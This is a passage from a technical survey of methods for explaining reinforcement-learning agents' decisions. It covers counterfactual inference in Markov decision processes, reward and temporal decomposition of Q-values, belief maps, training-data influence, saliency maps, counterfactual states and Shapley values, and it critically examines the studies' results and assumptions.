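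But nobody observes the noise, and the data don't determine how it affects outcomes. Suppose drugs A and B each cure half of all patients, and a patient who took A was not cured. If the same people respond to both drugs, B would have failed too. If B works in exactly the people for whom A fails, it would have cured this patient. If the two responses are unrelated, B would have had a 50% chance of curing them. All three accounts predict the same cure rates, and no record shows one patient taking both drugs in the same circumstances, so collecting more records would not show which account is right.

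Tsirtsis and colleagues settle the matter by assumption. Their Gumbel-max model adds a random number to the logarithm of each possible next state's probability and picks the state with the highest total:

s_{t+1} = argmax_s [ log P(s | s_t, a_t) + u_{t,s} ]

The random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, so each state comes up with the right probability. The model also has counterfactual stability, meaning the outcome switches to another state only if changing the action raises that state's probability relative to the observed state's. The method then searches for the best alternative sequence that changes at most k actions.

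They applied the method to records of 73 people in therapy for depression, with five levels of severity and eleven session themes. Allowing up to three changes of theme improved the estimated outcome modestly for most patients, and by more than 3% for a fifth of patients. For one patient, whose estimated improvement was 9.5%, the method replaced some sessions on restructuring thoughts with sessions on behavioural activation around the time the depression worsened. A clinical psychologist found this sensible. Her judgement supports the recommendation as general practice, but she couldn't know how the changes would have affected that patient. Human therapists had chosen the themes, so the method explained an outcome rather than a trained agent's policy, though it could also explain the outcomes of an agent's episodes.

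*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) calculates how far counterfactual answers can differ between noise models. In its small example, a transition with probability 0.4 has occurred, and the reader wants to know what would have happened from another state, which leads to state 0 with probability 0.4 and to state 2 with probability 0.6. The noise values that produce the observed transition could all lead to state 0 from there, or all to state 2, so the counterfactual probability of state 0 can be anything from 0 to 1. The Gumbel-max model gives 0.35, but a reader who sees only that figure can't tell how much it depends on the choice of noise model. The paper narrows the range by adding assumptions, one of which is that an outcome that could have followed the observed action, but didn't, can't become more likely in the counterfactual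 case. States 0 and 2 were both such outcomes, so their probabilities can't rise above 0.4 and 0.6. Since the two must add up to 1, the answer for state 0 is exactly 0.4, though this answer also depends on the assumptions.

In practice, somebody has usually estimated the transition probabilities too. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, calculate bounds that allow for both problems. In one grid task, the true expected return of the policy they evaluated was 333, and the average bounds on its counterfactual return were:

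| Data used to estimate the transitions | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simulated paths | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 simulated paths | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 simulated paths | 241 | 389 |
| Exact probabilities | 249 | 387 |

A hundred times more data narrows the range from 215 to 148. Even when the probabilities are known exactly, the range is still 138, because the noise model remains unknown and the method combines the steps cautiously. Lally and colleagues also found that Gumbel-max often underestimates how many actions would have had to change. An explainer who relies on it may tell a hospital that one different dose would have saved a patient when this is true under only one of many possible noise models.

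Even a correct sequence of changes may not help the reader. *ACTER* (2024) tested such explanations on 60 people who watched simulated motorway crashes. Half were shown an earlier action that the agent could have changed and what it should have done instead. The other half were shown only the action. The fuller explanations did not help non-experts diagnose and correct the failures.

### States the agent could actually reach

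A counterfactual explanation can also describe a changed situation in which the agent would have acted differently. The smallest input change that flips an action may produce an impossible state, or one that looks similar to the current state but takes many moves to reach. *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) therefore considers only states that the agent can reach through real actions. It tries out sequences of actions in the environment from the current state and keeps the states in which the agent would choose the action the user asked about.

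Among the candidate states, Gajcin and Dusparic's method prefers those that are few steps away and that the agent would probably reach by following its own policy. It also repeats each sequence to see how reliably it leads to the requested action, since a tree may grow back or a wall reappear in the meantime. Ten repetitions are rather few, because a sequence that works 90% of the time will succeed in all ten about 35% of the time and look completely reliable. The method uses Q-values to estimate what the agent is likely to do, so it needs a substitute for agents that don't have them.

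RACCER was compared with GANterfactual-RL, which trains a neural network on recorded states to turn one state into another. In a grid game where the agent has to shoot a dragon, 24% of the states that GANterfactual-RL produced broke the game's rules, and the agent took the requested action in only 58% of all the states it produced. By design, every state RACCER returns follows the rules and leads the agent to take the requested action, but RACCER found no such state for about a quarter of the requests. Most of those requests concerned actions that a well-trained agent would never take. In a study with 121 people, those who saw RACCER's explanations correctly predicted 76% of the agents' actions, against 71% for the other group. They were no better at choosing which of two agents suited a given aim (53% against 59%, not a significant difference).

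In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) provide both methods in a software library called EARL, along with two faster versions of RACCER. One looks ahead from the current state. The other goes back a few steps and looks for past actions that would have led to a different decision. They tested the library on an agent that moves bicycles between five stations in a simulated hire scheme, and had to add a function that sets the simulator to a chosen state.

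For 100 of the agent's decisions, all the states found by searching the simulator were plausible, compared with 82% of those from GANterfactual-RL. A search took between 35 and 191 seconds on average, while GANterfactual-RL took less than a millisecond but had first trained for more than half a day. Gajcin and colleagues did not test whether the explanations helped users.

"Plausible" here means that the numbers respect limits such as a station's capacity. Any state the search finds can arise in the simulator, but the simulator may be wrong about demand. If the simulator underestimates how many people cycle to work on Mondays, the library may give the explanation that the agent would have sent bicycles elsewhere if a surplus had built up, even though that surplus never appears on a real Monday.

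### Checking every outcome at once

*Probabilistic model checking* calculates the probability of an event over all possible futures, rather than sampling some of them as rollouts do. Once a policy has fixed the action in every state, what happens next depends only on chance, so an algorithm can calculate how likely the agent is to, for example, collide within 30 steps. Gross used it to calculate the probability of survival under the sepsis policy.

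Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use model checking to explain a *shield*, a component that blocks any action whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold. They define the risk of action a in state s over the next h steps as

risk(s, a, h) = Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) · risk(s′, h − 1)

where risk(s′, h − 1) is the lowest probability of an accident that any policy could achieve from s′. In their example, a vehicle is at position 3 and an obstacle at position 7. Keeping the same speed takes the vehicle to position 5, from which even braking leads to a collision within two steps. The shield therefore blocks that action. A user who asks why sees a small decision tree that classifies the situation by its distance from the obstacle, followed by a tree of the possible futures.

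This explains why keeping speed is dangerous, but not why the agent's network selected braking, which may have had nothing to do with the obstacle. The risk is also calculated as if everything after the first action were as safe as possible. An action might carry a 1% risk if the agent brakes next, but this agent may always accelerate next and crash half the time. Explaining the risk that the agent itself creates requires checking its own policy, as Gross did.

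Because the result is exact, errors in the model are easy to overlook. If the vehicle in the model stops within one step but the real one needs two, the calculation can return a risk of exactly zero for an action that causes a crash.

### What held-out transitions reveal

The usual way to test a learned environment model is to set aside some recorded transitions, fit the model to the rest and see how well it predicts the ones it hasn't seen. If the model T̂ gives probabilities, a common measure is

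error = −(1/N) Σ_i log T̂(s′_i | s_i, a_i)

where N is the number of held-out transitions. The error is large when the model gave a low probability to what actually happened. A model that rules out falling into the trap gets an infinite error as soon as the held-out data contain one fall. The same test would expose a simulator that underestimates demand for bicycles on Mondays. It differs from the fidelity tests that Madumal and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues ran, which measure how well a graph predicts the agent's actions.

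A model's average error over all transitions can hide the errors that matter most for an explanation. The answer to "Why not brake?" depends on what the model predicts after braking, which the agent may seldom do. Suppose 99% of the records show the agent's usual actions, and the model is wrong about 1% of those and half of the rest. Its overall error rate is only about 1.5%. The explainer should therefore calculate the error separately for the alternative action, in states like the one in question. If there are too few such records to calculate it, the explanation has little basis either.

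Errors also build up over time. If a model predicts 99% of single steps correctly and its mistakes are independent, it will get all fifty steps of a rollout right about 61% of the time. Comparing whole predicted sequences with recorded ones gives a better idea than single-step accuracy of how many steps ahead an explanation is reliable.

A model can score perfectly on prediction and still be wrong about what an action causes. If doctors give a drug mainly to the sickest patients and the records don't show how sick they were, a model may correctly predict that patients on the drug die more often. The prediction will hold for new patients of the same doctors, but the model will still be wrong about what happens when someone withholds the drug. An explainer with a simulator can catch this mistake by choosing the action independently of the patient's condition.

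The choice of noise model is harder to test. The three accounts of drugs A and B have identical errors on any held-out set, and randomly assigning the drugs would not distinguish them either. A simulator that can restore its random-number generator gives a definite answer about what would have happened in a single episode, but only because its programmers chose a noise model when they wrote it.

Prediction error also measures only how well the model predicts the environment. An accurate model can be used to show that braking prevented a crash, but the network may have braked because of a shadow on the road. Testing for this requires changing the network's input and checking whether it still brakes.

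## Explaining actions by the rewards and futures the agent learned to expect

A model of the environment can predict what would happen if a car braked, whether or not the agent has learned anything about it. Many agents also make their own prediction, the Q-value, but as in the corridor example, this single number doesn't indicate which states or rewards will follow. Researchers have therefore split Q-values by kind of reward, time step and future state. Saulières counts 10 works that explain an action by the rewards the agent expects and 16 that explain it by the states it expects. These methods don't need an environment model, but most change how the agent trains.

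### One Q-function for each part of the reward

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, start with a reward that is the sum of several named parts. The Q-value is then a sum too:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

Here Q_c is the expected return from part c of the reward alone, such as fuel. The agent learns a separate Q-function for each part and takes the action with the highest total, so the explanation uses the same values the agent used to choose the action.

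Suppose a delivery robot is choosing between routes A and B:

| | Fuel | Safety | Delivery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | −2 | −1 | +10 | 7 |
| Route B | −1 | −6 | +12 | 5 |
| A minus B | −1 | +5 | −2 | +2 |

The robot takes A, which scores 2 higher. Juozapaitis and colleagues call the bottom row a *reward difference explanation*. It is easy to read when the reward has three parts, but the reward for one agent that plays the computer game Dota 2 has over ten.

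For longer lists, they define a *minimal sufficient explanation* as the fewest advantages of the chosen action, taken largest first, whose sum exceeds its total disadvantages. Here the disadvantages are 1 for fuel and 2 for delivery, or 3 in total, so the safety advantage of 5 is enough by itself.

The explanation also lists just enough disadvantages to show that every listed advantage was needed. Together, these disadvantages must exceed the sum of all the listed advantages except the smallest. Here safety is the only advantage, so the sum is 0 and either disadvantage would be enough. The method uses the larger one, delivery, and leaves out fuel. The explanation is that the robot took A because it expects fewer safety penalties, even though it expects to earn less from the delivery.

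These figures cover everything the robot expects until the end of the episode, so they depend on what it will do later. Training has to take this into account. Juozapaitis and colleagues update each part with

Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α [ r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺) − Q_c(s, a) ]

where a⁺ is the action with the highest *total* value in the next state. An earlier method, the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), instead lets each part assume that the agent will next do whatever is best for that part. In a small grid with cliffs, gold and treasure, the HRA agent stood directly below a treasure chest and kept walking into a wall. The split values showed why. Taking the treasure would end the episode, and the Q-function for gold still counted on gold that the agent could fetch later. The agent never fetched it, because its other Q-functions had other plans.

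Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that their update converges to the correct value for every part, given a table of values and enough experience. They also compared both methods with the exact values for the grid, and their method's error fell almost to zero while HRA's stayed large. The network in this test was effectively a table, because it had one input for each cell of the grid and no hidden layers. The result is therefore weak evidence about agents that work from images.

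Their other test used Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft has to land on a pad. Its reward includes *shaping rewards*, which are extra rewards that guide the agent while it learns, such as one for getting closer to the pad. The explanations showed that shaping rewards determined almost every decision, even near the ground, where one would expect the crash penalty to matter most. Juozapaitis and colleagues conclude that the true reward hardly influenced the agent. But each comparison changes only one action and assumes that the agent follows its usual policy afterwards. A skilled agent can recover from one badly timed engine burst, so the expected crash penalty may be close to zero for both actions. The bar for crashing would then be short even if the agent had learned to avoid crashes above all else.

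Split values can also reveal errors in training. The HRA agent predicted large positive returns from parts of the reward that can only be negative, such as the penalty for high speed, and nobody would have noticed this from the total alone. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced the error to the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. It had produced small positive values early on, which later updates amplified.

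*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) extends the approach to actor-critic agents, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates values. The paper uses the split values to diagnose why a design isn't learning well. In these agents, however, the values only guide training, so a bar chart of them shows the second network's estimates for an action, but the first network may still choose differently.

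### Rewards without natural parts

If a treatment policy is rewarded only for a patient's survival, splitting the Q-value by reward just gives back the same Q-value. The method also fails when the total reward isn't a sum of separate parts. If the delivery robot is rewarded only when it both delivers the parcel and breaks nothing, there is no separate reward for safety.

Even when the parts of a reward add up to the total, the reward can be split in more than one way. Suppose the robot's designer had put safety and delivery under one heading, "service". Route A would then be 3 better on service and 1 worse on fuel, and the explanation would be that A offers better service. The robot's choice and its total Q-values would be the same, but the reader would no longer learn that A is the worse route for deliveries.

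*TalkToAgent* (2025), a system that uses language models to answer questions about agents, splits the reward into components automatically. A language model reads the reward function's code, identifies the components and rewrites the code to return each one separately. This saves the designer work, but it can only find components that are already in the code. *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (2019) learns a split from scratch, looking for parts such that an agent pursuing one doesn't collect the others. Somebody still has to work out what each learned part means.

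Another solution is to predict something other than reward. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent by Lin and colleagues that first predicts outcomes chosen by the user and then calculates its Q-value from those predictions. For the treatment policy, the outcomes might be low blood pressure or kidney failure. The user has to choose outcomes that matter for survival, because the explanation can't include an outcome that nobody listed.

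### When the agent expects its rewards

Two actions can have similar Q-values and very different futures. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With γ = 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. Split by time step, they are:

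| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

Both routes earn 4 points before discounting. The drone prefers the coins because most of them come sooner.

To produce such a table, Towers and colleagues give the network one output for each of the next N steps and a last output for everything after that. The agent adds these outputs up to choose an action. In training, the first output is trained to match the reward the agent has just received, and each later output is trained to match the one before it in the next state, since a reward that is five steps away now will be four steps away after one move. The outputs add up to a Q-value, but they can't be recovered from the Q-value alone.

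Towers and colleagues retrained existing Atari agents to give the longer output. In one set of runs, the retrained agents scored 399 in Breakout, 1,444 in Space Invaders and 2,756 in Ms. Pacman, compared with 387, 1,324 and 2,433 for the originals, so the longer output does little harm to performance. But the retrained agent is a different network, and similar scores don't establish that the original expected the same rewards at the same times.

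In Space Invaders, the agent predicted a reward every eight or nine steps, which fits how often it can shoot. In the submarine game Seaquest, Towers and colleagues compared the predictions for firing and for doing nothing. The agent expected a reward sooner if it fired, but after that reward the two predictions were the same. The choice affected only when the agent would score, probably because an agent that waits will fire a moment later anyway.

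Averages can still hide what the agent expects, because different futures can have the same average reward at every step. Suppose the agent predicts an average reward of 0.5 at step 23 and again at step 24, where any reward is worth 1. It may be certain of getting one reward but unsure at which step, or each reward may be an independent coin toss, in which case it gets nothing a quarter of the time.

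Ruggeri and colleagues also split the future by time, but they train a separate predictor for an existing policy without changing it. The predictor learns from recorded transitions, without an environment model, and can predict events as well as rewards. For the agent with a 5% chance of falling into a trap at each step, the predictor would ideally give 5% for the first step, 4.75% for the second and so on.

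Anything beyond the last predicted step is missing from the explanation. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the missing part of the Q-value can be as large as γᴴ/(1 − γ), where H is the number of predicted steps. With γ = 0.99 and 40 steps, that is 67 out of a possible 100.

Because this predictor is separate from the agent, it can be right about the future when the agent is wrong. For example, it may correctly put the chance of a fall at 5% when the agent's Q-values reflect a chance of 1%. Judging whether the policy is safe requires the correct 5% figure, but explaining why the agent went near the trap requires the 1% reflected in its Q-values.

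### Can anyone recover the expected future from Q-values?

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, ask which future states an agent expected when it chose an action. They argue that nobody can recover these expectations after ordinary training. Their theorem states that post hoc interpretation is impossible in any Markov decision process with several optimal policies, because of what they call *value ambiguity*.

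The proof uses a small chain of states without discounting. The agent starts in s₀, where action a₀ leads to s₁ and action a₁ leads to s₂. Neither move earns a reward. The next action does, and these are the Q-values after perfect training:

| State | Value of a₀ | Value of a₁ |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ | 2 | 2 |
| s₁ | 2 | 1 |
| s₂ | 1 | 2 |

The agent can earn a reward of 2 through either s₁ or s₂, so someone who knows only that s₀ has a value of 2 can't tell which way the agent expects to go.

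This is true, but the proof considers only a single value. An explainer who has the whole table and also knows the dynamics can run the policy forward. If the agent takes a₀, it reaches s₁, where a₀ has the higher value (2 against 1), so it takes a₀ again. If it takes a₁, it reaches s₂ and takes a₁ again. Yau and colleagues say it is impossible to answer how the expected states differ between two actions, but the question has an exact answer in their own example. Only the tie in s₀ is unresolved, and the explainer can report both routes or look up how the program breaks ties.

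Without the dynamics, even the full Q-table doesn't determine which state follows a₀ in s₀. The value of 2 for a₀ implies that the next state has an action worth 2, but s₁ and s₂ both have one. The problem doesn't depend on having several optimal policies, although the theorem's wording suggests it does. The drone clearly prefers flying down, but we can't tell from its Q-value of 3.52 when it will get the coins.

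The limit also applies to finding out what the agent learned to expect in training, even for someone who knows the dynamics. Running the policy forward shows what will happen now, which may differ from what the agent learned to expect. Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack agent thoroughly and another on a small, fixed set of recorded experience. The second agent overestimated how often it would go bust after taking another card, so it stopped drawing too early. A forward run shows the agent stopping early, but not the mistaken expectation that made it stop.

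### Belief maps

Yau and colleagues' solution is to record the expected states while the agent learns. For each state and action, they keep a *belief map*, H(s, a), which contains the expected number of future visits to every state–action pair, with later visits counting for less. Whenever Q-learning updates a Q-value, the method updates the corresponding map in the same way:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [ 1_{s,a} + γ H(s′, a*) − H(s, a) ]

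Here 1_{s,a} is a map with a 1 for the current state-action pair and 0 everywhere else, and a* is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. The rule is the Q-learning update with this map in place of the reward.

The corridor shows how this works. Start with empty maps, α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. When the agent first leaves through the lower exit, the map for moving down from s₃ gets an entry of 0.5 for that same move. In the next episode the agent moves down from s₂, and the map for that move gets two entries:

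- for moving down from s₂: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- for moving down from s₃: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225

After enough training, these entries approach 1 and 0.9. The map then shows that the agent expects to move down from s₃ next, which the Q-value of 0.9 does not show.

A belief map is *consistent* with the Q-values if multiplying each expected visit by its reward and adding up the results gives the Q-value:

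Σ_{s′,a′} H(s, a)[s′, a′] · R(s′, a′) = Q(s, a)

In the corridor, only moving down from s₃ earns a reward, so after the second episode the sum is 0.225 × 1, which equals the agent's Q-value at that point. Yau and colleagues prove that the sum and the Q-value are always equal if both start at zero, because every update uses the same learning rate, discount and next action for both. The proof assumes that each state and action has one fixed reward. This assumption does not hold in blackjack, where the payout depends on the dealer's hand, so Yau and colleagues added separate states for going bust, winning, drawing and losing.

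Consistency is a weaker test than it seems, because the sum ignores every pair that has no reward. Each map in the corridor has six entries, and the test checks only one, so a map in which the agent wandered up and down before leaving could pass. This doesn't matter much with a table, since the maps and the Q-values come from the same updates. It matters with deep networks because a second network has to learn the maps from its own random starting weights, so the proof fails at the first step. Yau and colleagues acknowledge that such a network could attribute the wrong intention to an agent. Correct sums would not rule this out.

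The maps are also large. The taxi task that Yau and colleagues use has 500 states and six actions, so a full set of maps has nine million entries (3,000 × 3,000).

Someone who saved every transition in order, along with the training settings, can replay the updates after training and build the same belief maps that would have been built during it. The maps cannot be recovered from the final Q-values alone.

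### Tracing an action to the training data

Training records can also help explain why the agent learned to act as it does. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) look for the experiences that made an action more likely. Their method is for agents trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm. In each round of PPO, the agent collects a batch of experience with its current policy and then updates the policy on that batch.

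The influence of record z_i is

I_i = Σ_j ∇f(θ_j) · ∇L(θ_j, z_i)

where θ_j are the network's weights at update j, L is the objective that PPO tries to increase, and the sum covers the updates that used the record. The target f is whatever needs explaining. For "why does the car slow down here?", it is the logarithm of the probability of slowing down in that state. A gradient, written ∇, gives the direction in which to change the weights so as to increase a quantity fastest. If a network had two weights and the target's gradient were (1, 2), a record with gradient (3, 1) would have an influence of 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5, so learning from it made slowing down more likely. A record with gradient (1, −2) would have an influence of −3 and made it less likely. Rachum and colleagues propose using a whole behaviour, such as their measure of tailgating, as the target.

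None of this can be calculated from the finished policy alone. For every step in the batch, somebody must have kept:

- the state, action and reward
- the probability that the policy gave to the action at the time
- the estimates of the state's value and the action's advantage

They also need the network's weights from each update, though a less demanding version of the method needs only the weights from the start of the round.

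Hu and colleagues used it to study how a driving agent learned to slow down behind another car. Early in training, the most influential records were those in which slowing down had seemed beneficial, whatever the situation. Later, the most influential records came mainly from times when the agent was close behind another car. Towards the end of training, most influences were near zero and showed no clear pattern.

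Hu and colleagues also looked for records that held back learning. In a small grid game, many of the most harmful records had badly wrong advantage estimates, which made a poor move look good or a good move look poor. To confirm this, they ran the policy many times from the same state and action, which requires a simulator that can return to a chosen state. Filtering out harmful records in every round let agents match ordinary training in 20–67% fewer rounds, while removing records at random made training worse.

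The method covers only one round at a time, but a record also changes the policy that collects the next batch. Hu and colleagues say their scores therefore have no clear counterfactual meaning. A high score doesn't establish that the agent would have behaved differently without the record.

In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) try to estimate how removing one record affects the agent through later updates and, in the full version, through the data that the changed policy would collect. In Lunar Lander, they found records that seemed harmful at first but improved the agent in the long run. Scores based on a single round also tended to overrate experience from late in an episode.

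They then removed groups of records, retrained the agents and compared the actual effects with the predicted ones. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a method put the groups in exactly the right order, and 0 that it did no better than chance:

| Method | Ant (four-legged robot) | HalfCheetah (two-legged robot) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Gradient influence without later effects | 0.06 | 0.14 |
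| RL-IF | 0.19 | 0.22 |

RL-IF is clearly better, but a correlation of about 0.2 is low, and the test covered only two rounds of training. Even so, when these scores were used for filtering, agents needed on average 42.8% fewer runs to reach the same performance as with ordinary training. Filtering can work despite the low correlation because it removes many records at once and the scores only have to be right on average, whereas an explanation that attributes an agent's behaviour to one experience has to be right about that experience.

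### Training again without one behaviour

If nobody kept the training records, an explainer can generate new data from the finished agent. Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, do this for agents with several objectives, such as running fast and saving energy. The user sets how much each objective counts, and TREX looks for the behaviours that tip the balance. It works in five steps:

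1. Run the agent with the chosen weights and record what it does.
2. Cut the recordings into short, overlapping segments and turn each one into a list of numbers with a neural network.
3. Group similar segments into clusters.
4. Train one policy to imitate the agent from all the recordings, and one more for each cluster, leaving that cluster out.
5. Compare the returns of these policies on each objective.

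For HalfCheetah, with speed and energy counting equally, the results were:

| Training data for the imitation | Return for speed | Return for saving energy |
|---|---|---|
| All segments | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Without cluster 0 | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| Without cluster 1 | 2,206 | 2,004 |
| Without cluster 2 | 1,273 | 2,360 |

Leaving out cluster 0 raised the return for speed by 34% and cut the return for saving energy by 15%. This suggests that the behaviour in cluster 0 saves energy but reduces speed. Rajapakse and colleagues state the opposite in their discussion, but their video frames show short, slow hops in cluster 0, which is consistent with the changes in return.

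Cluster 1 is harder to explain. According to Rajapakse and colleagues, it contains long, fast strides, as cluster 2 does, yet leaving it out made the imitation 24% faster. Its strides may be slower than they look, or training a new policy may change the returns this much by chance. The published results don't show how much the returns vary between training runs.

All these comparisons are also between imitations of the agent, which may not behave like it. With weights of 0.25 for speed and 0.75 for saving energy, a simulated swimming robot had a speed return of 51, while its imitation had 70. Leaving out a cluster changed the imitation's return by at most 19 points, about the same as the difference between the imitation and the agent.

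## Explaining actions by the inputs and moments that mattered

TREX had to train a new policy for every behaviour it examined. It takes much less computation to keep the same agent, change what it sees and check whether it still acts the same way. But a network can't run with part of its input missing, so the explainer has to replace whatever it removes, and choosing a sensible replacement requires knowing what the agent could have seen instead.

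### Saliency maps

The simplest saliency maps use gradients to highlight the parts of an image that most affect the agent's output. For an agent with Q-values, each pixel's score is

w = ∂Q(s, a)/∂s

which measures how quickly the Q-value of action a changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter. A single calculation covers the whole image, but it requires the network's weights.

A gradient measures only the effect of very small changes to an input. Suppose a Q-value depends on the brightness x of one pixel as min(1, 3x), and the pixel is at full brightness (x = 1). Making the pixel slightly darker doesn't change the Q-value, so the gradient is zero. The saliency map therefore leaves the pixel out, even though turning it black would reduce the Q-value from 1 to 0.

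Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found gradient maps hard to read and blurred small regions instead. To test the point (i, j), they replace the current frame I with

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M_ij) + A(I) ⊙ M_ij

Here A(I) is a blurred copy of the frame, ⊙ multiplies images pixel by pixel, and M_ij is a mask that is strongest at (i, j) and fades with distance. The result is the original frame with a blurred patch. The score of the point is

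S(i, j) = ½ ‖π_u(I) − π_u(I′)‖²

where π_u is the list of raw scores that the network gives to the actions before it turns them into probabilities. If the blur changes three raw scores from (2, 1, 0) to (1, 2, 0), then S = ½ (1 + 1 + 0) = 1. Greydanus and colleagues test every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 blurred versions of an 80 × 80 frame. They also make a second map that measures changes in the agent's value estimate.

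The raw scores can be misleading because only their differences affect the probabilities. If the blur raises all three scores by 2, to (4, 3, 2), then S = 6 even though the agent's policy hasn't changed. Greydanus and colleagues chose raw scores because they gave sharper maps, but a map based on probabilities would avoid this problem.

One of Greydanus and colleagues' agents beat the built-in opponent at Pong more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent couldn't return. While the agent was lining up this shot, the map highlighted the agent's paddle and very little else, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works because the game and the opponent are completely predictable. This may be right, but the agent has a memory, and blurring the ball in one frame doesn't erase what it remembers from earlier frames, so it may still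 have been using the ball's position. Testing the agent against an opponent that moves differently would be more direct.

Pixels are also an awkward unit for an explanation. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, score whole objects by painting over each one with the background colour:

w = Q(s, a) − Q(s_o, a)

where s_o is the image without object o. They call an object "good" if w is positive and "bad" if it is negative. Suppose that in Ms. Pacman the agent goes right, with a Q-value of 10. Without the nearby pellets the value would be 7, and without a certain ghost it would be 14. The pellets score +3 and the ghost −4, so the ghost seems to count against going right. But if the same ghost lowers the value of going left by 9, it may be the very reason that the agent goes right. The explainer has to calculate the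 scores for both actions to find this out. VisionMask, a method from *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024), makes such comparisons easier by training a separate network that produces one map for each action.

Methods that alter the image follow much the same procedure and differ largely in how they alter it, as *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) describes. Some blur a patch, some cover it, and one called RISE applies many random masks. Atrey and colleagues object that such edits can produce images the game would never show, but some edits are less likely to do so than others. A pellet covered with background colour looks just like one Ms. Pacman has already eaten, whereas Pong never shows a blurred ball.

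### The smallest change that flips the action

A saliency map indicates where the agent's output is sensitive, but not what would have to be different for it to act differently. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, answer the second question with a picture. Given a frame and an alternative action, their method draws a similar frame in which the agent would supposedly take that action. It works in four steps:

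1. Record the trained agent as it plays for 25 million steps.
2. Train one network to compress each frame into a description that reveals as little as possible about the agent's action, and another to redraw the frame from this description and the agent's action probabilities.
3. Take the agent's internal representation of the frame and search for a nearby representation that would make it choose the alternative action.
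4. Redraw the frame with the action probabilities that go with the new representation.

The search in step 3 minimises

‖z − z₀‖² + log(1 − π(z, a′))

where z₀ is a compressed version of the original representation and a′ is the alternative action. The first term keeps the change small, and the second falls as a′ becomes more likely.

In Space Invaders, for example, the method removed an enemy to show when the agent would have moved right instead of moving left and shooting. In Seaquest, one generated picture contained two submarines, although the recordings never showed more than one. The generator apparently could not determine the submarine's position and drew it in two places.

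Even a realistic picture may not make the agent choose a′. The search ensures only that the new internal representation leads to a′, and a separate network then generates the picture from that representation, possibly inaccurately. The picture is also a single frame, while the agent receives the last four. Checking the explanation therefore requires combining the picture with three earlier frames and giving all four to the agent. The pictures from GANterfactual-RL often failed this kind of check.

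Olson and colleagues compared their generated pictures with a method that searches recordings for the most similar frame in which the agent acted differently. These frames are always real, but even among 25 million, the closest match was often quite different from the original. Sixty people had to identify which of two Space Invaders agents was faulty, in that it couldn't see its own ship. They answered once after watching videos and again after seeing the explanations. Among those who saw generated pictures, the share of correct answers rose from 57% to 90%. Among those who saw recorded frames, it fell from 63% to 47%, though this drop was not statistically significant. The generated pictures never moved the faulty agent's ship, which revealed the fault, while recorded frames sometimes did. However, Olson and colleagues had adjusted the generator for the faulty agent to make its changes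 easier to see, which may have helped.

If the input is a short list of separate features, the explainer can search for the smallest change that alters the agent's action. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) starts from the current state and checks which action the policy would choose after every possible change of one unit, then two units, and so on. Moving by one cell counts as one unit, as does changing a category such as the passenger's destination. The search returns the closest states in which the action changes, and the connected region of states around the original in which it stays the same. It needs only the agent's chosen actions, and it describes them exactly.

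In the taxi task, Elashkin and Grumberg examined a trained agent that had just reached its passenger and chose to pick them up. Moving the taxi or the passenger by one unit changed the action. The region in which the action stayed the same contained only three states, which differed in the passenger's destination. The task has four destinations, so the fourth must have changed the action too. It was presumably the taxi's location, where the passenger would already have arrived. That state can't occur during an episode, so the agent's response to it reveals little about how it decides to pick people up. Elashkin and Grumberg acknowledge that their search includes states the agent may be unable to reach.

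### Sharing credit among features

Changing one input at a time can miss inputs that are redundant with each other. Suppose a car brakes if either of two warning lights is on, and both are on. Hiding one light doesn't stop the car from braking, so each light would get a score of zero, even though the lights are the only reason the car brakes.

*Shapley values*, which come from game theory, solve this by considering every combination of features. Imagine revealing the features to the agent one by one in a random order. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output at the moment when somebody reveals it:

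φ_i = Σ_{C ⊆ F∖{i}} [ |C|! (|F| − |C| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

F is the set of all features, C is a set of features the agent has already been given, and v(C) is the output when it is given only those. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in C come before feature i in a random ordering. In the braking example, whichever light comes first in the ordering makes the car brake and the other adds nothing, so each gets half the credit.

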